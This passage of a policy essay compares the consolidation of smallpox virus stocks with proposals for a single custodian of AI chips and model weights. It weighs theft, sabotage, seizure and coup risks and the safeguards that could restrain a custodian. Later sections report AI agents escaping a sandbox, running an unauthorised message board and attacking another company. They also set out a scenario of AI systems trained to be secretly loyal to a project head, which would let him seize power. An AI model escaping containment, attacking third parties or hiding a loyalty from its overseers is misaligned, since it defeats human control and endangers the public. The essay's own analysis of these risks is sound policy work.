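Stored smallpox material had caused earlier outbreaks in northern China, between 1962 and 1965. Before vaccination, healers in many countries deliberately infected people with a small amount of smallpox, hoping for a mild case that would leave them immune. Some in northern China went on storing infectious material in sealed jars after the disease had disappeared there. Fenner and colleagues write that WHO did not learn of the outbreaks until 1984, four years after it declared the world free of smallpox.

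Laboratories could also have the virus without realising it. Between 1964 and 1975, researchers in the Netherlands and Moscow reported finding a new virus, "whitepox", in samples from monkeys and other animals. The reports were alarming because an animal carrier could have brought smallpox back. DNA analysis later showed that whitepox was ordinary smallpox virus, which had most likely contaminated the samples in the laboratory.

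### Rebuilding a virus from its sequence

All these failures involved old virus that someone had kept. In January 2018, a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada published a way to make a related virus, horsepox, without a sample of it. Hoping to develop a vaccine, the team had assembled live horsepox virus from pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Press reports put the cost at about $100,000. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but the work made it much harder to argue that locking up the remaining vials would prevent anyone from obtaining smallpox.

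An expert group convened by WHO had already concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning, and the advisory committee learned of Evans's result in 2016, more than a year before publication. In 2021 WHO advisers discussed a laboratory that had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its genetic sequence before the laboratory's country had reported any infections.

The smallpox sequence became public partly because of the effort to destroy the virus. In 1986 and 1990, WHO's committee on smallpox and related viruses said it wanted the stocks destroyed, but only after sequencing had progressed enough to leave scientists a record of the virus. By late 1998, scientists had sequenced one strain completely and two others almost completely.

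The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a 2024 campaigners' commentary, claims that destroying the stocks in 1996 would have prevented the risk of synthesis because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. That is very doubtful, since the committee recommended the 1996 date after reviewing progress on the sequencing, according to the history in the Institute of Medicine's report.

### A destruction date that keeps moving

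The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* says the stocks were originally due to be destroyed in 1993, but pressure from the United States and other rich countries delayed this. In 1994 WHO's committee voted unanimously for destruction, with all but two members favouring June 1996. In 1999, five of its nine members wanted immediate destruction, two wanted to wait for a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus indefinitely.

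| Year | What the World Health Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999, if a later Assembly confirms it |
| 1999 | Keep them until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for more research, with no date for destruction |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, and discuss a date in 2014 |
| 2024 | Keep them, and review the decision by 2029 |

Countries that had suffered smallpox most recently tended to favour destruction, because they feared an accident or theft more than they valued the research. CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* reports that 27 countries backed the American request for more time at the 2011 Assembly, while only seven supported Iran, which led the opposition.

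Supporters of keeping the virus used to worry about losing scientific information and setting a precedent for deliberately wiping out a species. Their more practical argument is that someone else may have a hidden stock of smallpox virus. If so, doctors will need drugs that work against the real virus, and tests on related viruses in animals may give misleading results. American government advisers made this case in 1995. But they expected the most important research to take three to five years, and said that if it did not get enough priority to be finished by then, that would suggest neither the research nor the virus was needed.

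The research has produced smallpox drugs. The United States approved the first, tecovirimat, in 2018, and Russia approved its own, NIOCH-14, in 2022. Governments also used vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world from 2022. WHO counted 124,753 confirmed mpox cases and 272 deaths in 128 countries by the end of 2024.

Campaigners object that the research never seems to end. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* said in 2012 that the number of projects should have been falling towards zero but was not. In 2019 most of WHO's advisers saw no need for live virus to develop further vaccines, but a majority still wanted it for work on drugs. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it.

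Drug development is the best remaining reason to keep the stocks. WHO reported in January 2024 that tecovirimat and NIOCH-14 work in similar ways and that mpox had become resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients who needed long treatment. A virus that resisted one drug might therefore resist both. By then WHO's advisers again considered access to live virus essential, and they agreed by consensus that the stocks should be kept, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

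Synthesis has weakened the arguments for both destroying and keeping the virus. Destroying the vials would no longer remove the danger, and governments could agree to rebuild the virus if they badly needed it. The choice is now between a small, continuing risk at two laboratories and a better chance of finding a third drug. Keeping the virus for that purpose is defensible, but the case would be stronger if the Assembly said which results would be enough. Any order to destroy the stocks would need the cooperation of the United States and Russia, because only they have access to the freezers.

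### Fewer accidents and no proof

The main benefit of consolidation is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each laboratory has a 1-in-500 chance per year of letting the virus out. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then:

75 laboratories: 1 − 0.998^75 = 14%

2 laboratories: 1 − 0.998^2 = 0.4%

The 1-in-500 figure is invented, but it isn't absurdly high. Britain alone had laboratory infections in London in 1973 and Birmingham in 1978. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since. The two remaining sites are also much better protected than most of the original 75, so the real improvement is probably larger. Having fewer sites also leaves fewer targets for thieves.

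The calculation counts only declared laboratories. Inspecting two buildings cannot show whether freezers elsewhere hold the virus, and undeclared samples could stay live for decades, as the vials found in 2014 did for about sixty years. A hidden copy of a model's weights would be at least as hard to rule out, and it would not degrade with age.

Governments rely on vaccines to protect against a hidden or rebuilt virus. WHO estimated in 2019 that the world had 600 to 700 million doses, roughly one for every twelve people. WHO's own reserve in Switzerland held 2.8 million doses, and member states had pledged another 27 million. That should be enough for a small outbreak, because WHO plans to vaccinate patients' contacts and emergency workers instead of whole populations. A large release in several cities at once would be much harder to contain.

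## Is one custodian safer than several?

Moving smallpox virus from 75 laboratories into two made an accident much less likely. The usual case for giving AI chips and model weights to one custodian is similar, that fewer sites mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. But this reasoning applies only to accidents and theft. A custodian can also lose everything to an army or a saboteur, or misuse what it holds, and having fewer custodians can make those failures worse.

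Nobody has good figures for any of these risks. The ones below are invented to show how the comparison works.

### Theft

Take five companies that each hold the weights of an equally capable model, and give each a 2% chance per year of losing them to a thief. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

A single custodian is safer only if its risk of theft is lower than the five companies' combined risk. At 8% a year, it would be four times as likely to be robbed as any one company but still slightly safer than the five together. If its risk were 2% a year, the same as each company's, the chance of a theft within ten years would be 18%, compared with 64% for the five companies.

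This works for weights because a thief needs only one copy. With chips, if five companies each hold a fifth and a thief empties one company's data centres, four-fifths are left. The average loss is 2% of the chips per year whether one custodian or five companies hold them, so gathering them in one place reduces theft only if the custodian guards them better than the companies did.

A single custodian's risk might not stay at 2%, because it would be a more tempting target, especially for China. Forethought therefore thinks centralising would probably do more to keep weights away from criminals and smaller states than from China, the rival that most worries the US government.

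### Sabotage and seizure

If each of the five holders has an independent 2% yearly chance of losing everything to a bomb or a cyberattack, the chance that all five lose everything in the same year is 0.02^5, or about 1 in 300 million. The chance that at least three do is about 1 in 13,000. For one custodian on one site, the chance of losing everything is still 2%.

MIRI's drafters want chips to be easy to disable, so they would count this partly as an advantage, but a hospital or power company that relied on the models would not.

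Seizure can be worse than sabotage, because whoever takes the site can use what is in it. If the host government seizes the sites, the number of owners hardly matters. Five companies with data centres in one country all face the same police and army, which could enter every building on the same day. Gomes cites data from 2025 that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States, where one government could take the chips even though many companies own them. Only putting chips in several countries would change that. Lilienthal's group wanted to spread atomic plants across countries in 1946 for the same reason.

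### Abuse and honest mistakes

If each holder also has a 2% yearly chance of misusing its models, the chance that at least one of five does so is again 9.6%. How much this matters depends on what someone can do with a fifth of the stock. Someone who wants help designing a biological weapon needs only one capable model, so every extra holder adds to the danger. But taking over a country requires overpowering everyone else, and a company with a fifth of the chips has four equals who might stop it, while a sole custodian has none.

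| Failure in a given year | Five independent holders at 2% each | One custodian at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| A thief gets the weights of a leading model | 9.6% | 2% |
| Saboteurs destroy the whole stock | About 1 in 300 million | 2% |
| A holder does harm that takes only one model | 9.6% | 2% |
| A holder turns the whole stock against the public | Only if all five conspire | 2% |

Honest mistakes follow the same pattern as the third row. It takes only one developer to misjudge a dangerous training run, and competition makes misjudgement more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about domestic competitors, though it would still have foreign ones. If its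 officials set the threshold in the wrong place, there would be no other domestic project to expose the mistake.

### Shared weaknesses

Real holders buy from the same suppliers and use similar methods, so their risks are not independent. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance that a thief finds a flaw that opens all five companies at once, perhaps in a chip they all use. Each company also has a separate risk of its own, just large enough to keep its total at 2%:

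Separate risk = 1 − 0.98 ÷ 0.99 = 1.01%

Chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.99 × 0.9899^5 = 5.9%

The chance of at least one theft falls from 9.6% to 5.9%. But if saboteurs could use the same flaw, the chance of losing everything at once would rise from 1 in 300 million to about 1 in 100. Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the protection against sabotage that comes from having several holders, and five holders are still more exposed to theft than one.

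Events in 2026 suggest that AI developers share a good deal of risk. In July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that should have had no internet access. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article on the security website War on the Rocks, reports that the agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then escaped through a weakness in the system and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task.

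Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported that models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site summarising an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Four competing companies had failed in much the same way. A fifth company using the same methods would probably have added little independence.

### How a custodian could take power

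Critics of centralisation worry most about misuse of the whole stock. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that check.

The loyalty of such systems could be open. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if his orders were illegal. The loyalty could also be secret, in which case a coup might go like this:

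1. The head of an AI project replaces its engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
2. He has them train the next generation of systems to be secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The armed forces buy systems from the project, test them and find nothing wrong.
5. He tells the systems to take over.

In a third route, a few people with far better AI than anyone else could use it to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a political takeover. They would not need loyal robots at the start. They might not need to control much of the army either, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

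Forethought argues that a single project would make all this easier. Outside auditors would know less than the project about how to hide or find a loyalty, and the project's own auditing systems might be compromised too. If several developers were about equally advanced, their systems could monitor one another. Something like this already happens between companies. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers, not a government inspector, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

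A sole developer would also have less reason to let outsiders use its best models, because it would have no competitors for customers. If it supplied all the government's AI, any hidden loyalty or security flaw would be in every AI system the government used. Forethought adds that because a president's attention is limited, having fewer projects would tie each one more closely to the White House and leave fewer independent centres of power.

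The secret-loyalty scenario requires many steps, and a government that kept people in charge of its weapons would block the last one. It also requires AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the report. Exclusive access is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on anyone automating an army, and developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become very large. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might then decide what happens to the rest of the world. The project could give power back, for example by publishing the weights, but nobody could force it to.

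### The companies that already hold this power

Supporters of a public custodian can reply that a few companies already have much of this power and answer to fewer people. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about leaving huge decisions to one person. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a strike.

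The president is still more accountable than AI executives are. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, the 25th Amendment provides another way to remove a president, and officers can refuse an order that violates the laws of war. The executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors.

The historian Adam Tooze, like the journalist Spencer Ackerman, questions the companies' motives. He writes in a *Financial Times* column, which Al Bayan carried in Arabic, that when the companies' heads warned of existential danger, many people suspected them of seeking rules to protect their own position.

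Forethought agrees that company heads are dangerous even when there are several companies. An executive could demand unmonitored access to a model without safeguards, on the grounds that monitoring slows him down, and his employees would find it hard to refuse. There also may not be several companies for long. Building a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, which are the usual conditions for a natural monopoly.

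So the companies are a poor safeguard. But the checks on a president that Gibbons lists all depend on other people, who have to carry out a launch order or tell Congress what is going on. A government AI project run mostly by AI systems would have far fewer people who could refuse an order or inform Congress. A public custodian would also belong to a government that already has an army, and it would be more accountable than a company only as long as it kept enough people in positions where they could object.

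The choice makes less difference for most of the world. A Brazilian cannot vote for the US president or for OpenAI's board. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. The rest already depend on foreign providers, and Gomes objects that this dependence does not by itself make anyone safer. A central custodian would improve their position only if it gave them guaranteed access or a vote.

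### What safeguards cost in time

Most proposals for a central custodian include ways to restrain it, and nearly all of them slow it down.

A board is the most commonly proposed check on a single custodian. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority over a US government project. The technical teams would have to present evidence that moving to the next stage was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The board would vote before the main training, after it, before anyone used the model inside the project, and each time the model was due to get access to more systems or data. If each review took two weeks, a model would spend at least eight weeks waiting for votes.

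Putting several states on the board would slow its decisions, since delegates would have to consult their governments. It would also make deadlock more likely. Forethought's draft treaty requires six of nine founders to consent to its most important decisions, so any four can block them.

Stopping should be much quicker than starting, because a pause is easy to reverse. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by going to one designated person. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. This would also let a disloyal employee stop the work under a false pretext, though only briefly.

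Good procedures can recover some of the lost time. The US government set up a system for urgent intelligence warnings in 1959, and within a year the average warning reached the White House in under an hour, down from nine and a half hours.

Dispersing sites protects against sabotage, and against seizure if the sites are in different countries. But if each of five sites keeps a full copy of the weights and has an independent 2% risk of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 9.6%. Splitting the decryption key among the sites would reduce that risk for a stored model, but unlocking it would have to wait until the sites agreed. Training across distant sites can also be slower because they have to exchange a lot of data.

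The project can also divide authority internally. Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of development, that more than one person review all code, and that no single person be able to open a model that lacks safeguards. Each extra approval takes time. A quicker measure is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ends and store it in several places. If anyone later changed the weights, they would no longer match the fingerprint, so a routine check would expose the tampering, though not a secret loyalty that the model already had when training ended.

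Finding one would take a serious outside audit, which needs a lot of access. Forethought proposes giving auditors the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code and its full change history. The audit could take weeks, and every auditor is one more person who might leak something. With only one leading project, auditors would also have to work without AI as good as the system they were checking.

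Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models before such models can be trained, and concludes that pauses are probably necessary. On that view, the delays are partly intended. A project that is a year ahead of its rivals can accept them, but if the lead were a month, its leaders would be under great pressure to drop the safeguards one by one.

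One way to restrain a custodian with less delay is to leave custody with one body but give several others access. Forethought would have one body's models serve many users, with different rules for different abilities:

- Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee them.
- People who protect critical systems would get hacking capabilities before anyone else, much as Anthropic did with Mythos.
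- Employees and auditors would share the systems that do AI research.
- Political parties, foreign governments and usually the public would be able to get strategic advice.

The custodian could also let competing companies adapt its models and sell access to them, which would spread power without requiring a vote on every decision. This arrangement would be fragile, however, because the custodian could withdraw the companies' access. A company that shares its models to stay in business has its own reason to continue, but a government monopoly would be sharing them under a policy that the next official could reverse.

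Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours a single project, but lists bureaucracy, worse decisions and concentrated power among that project's main drawbacks compared with well-regulated private development.

### How far the nuclear comparison helps

Much of the case both for and against central custody comes from nuclear history. American officials also draw the comparison. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

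Gibbons thinks such comparisons are leading policy astray. Her clearest example is "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. The armed forces keep warheads away from almost everyone, while AI companies make money by getting models to as many people as possible. She argues that advanced models need the same level of surety if they are as dangerous as some experts claim, but she doubts that it is achievable. Unlike warheads, AI models can also search for weaknesses in their containment, as OpenAI's agents did in their sandbox. She suggests more modest measures than central custody: stricter test environments, delays before releasing more capable models, tight limits on AI that improves itself, and rules that apply to every developer.

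Gibbons recalls the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. Germany never came close to a bomb, so the race that justified the Manhattan Project was largely imaginary, though nobody in Washington could have known that in 1939. A government that centralised AI to beat China could make the same mistake with less excuse, because outsiders can now estimate the size of a Chinese data centre from satellite photographs.

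Other critics object to the analogy as a whole. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for policy to be based on the comparison. The *Foreign Affairs* article objects that the analogy makes nuclear governance look more successful than it has been. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people reach for the nuclear arms race because they know it ended without catastrophe, and that the story comforts them without their having to say why. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should concentrate on governing AI at home before attempting international frameworks.

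*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, gives the fullest defence of the comparison. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list but denies that they make the comparison useless. Researchers also use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what failed, and to get ambitious ideas considered. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium closely, and even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

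Two of the works she reviews bear on the number of custodians. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of nuclear arms races with models of patent races. They found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. That counts against having several equal holders. Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security like that at Los Alamos would let the main ideas leak. Rivals would stay close behind, and a single project would have little time for safety work. That weakens the argument that one project could build a long lead and then slow down.

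Hatz's method limits her defence of the nuclear analogy. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so everyone in her sample had already found the comparison worth using. Her review shows convincingly that researchers get ideas from nuclear history, but it cannot show whether those ideas lead to better policy than ideas from aviation or finance, or ideas developed without an analogy.
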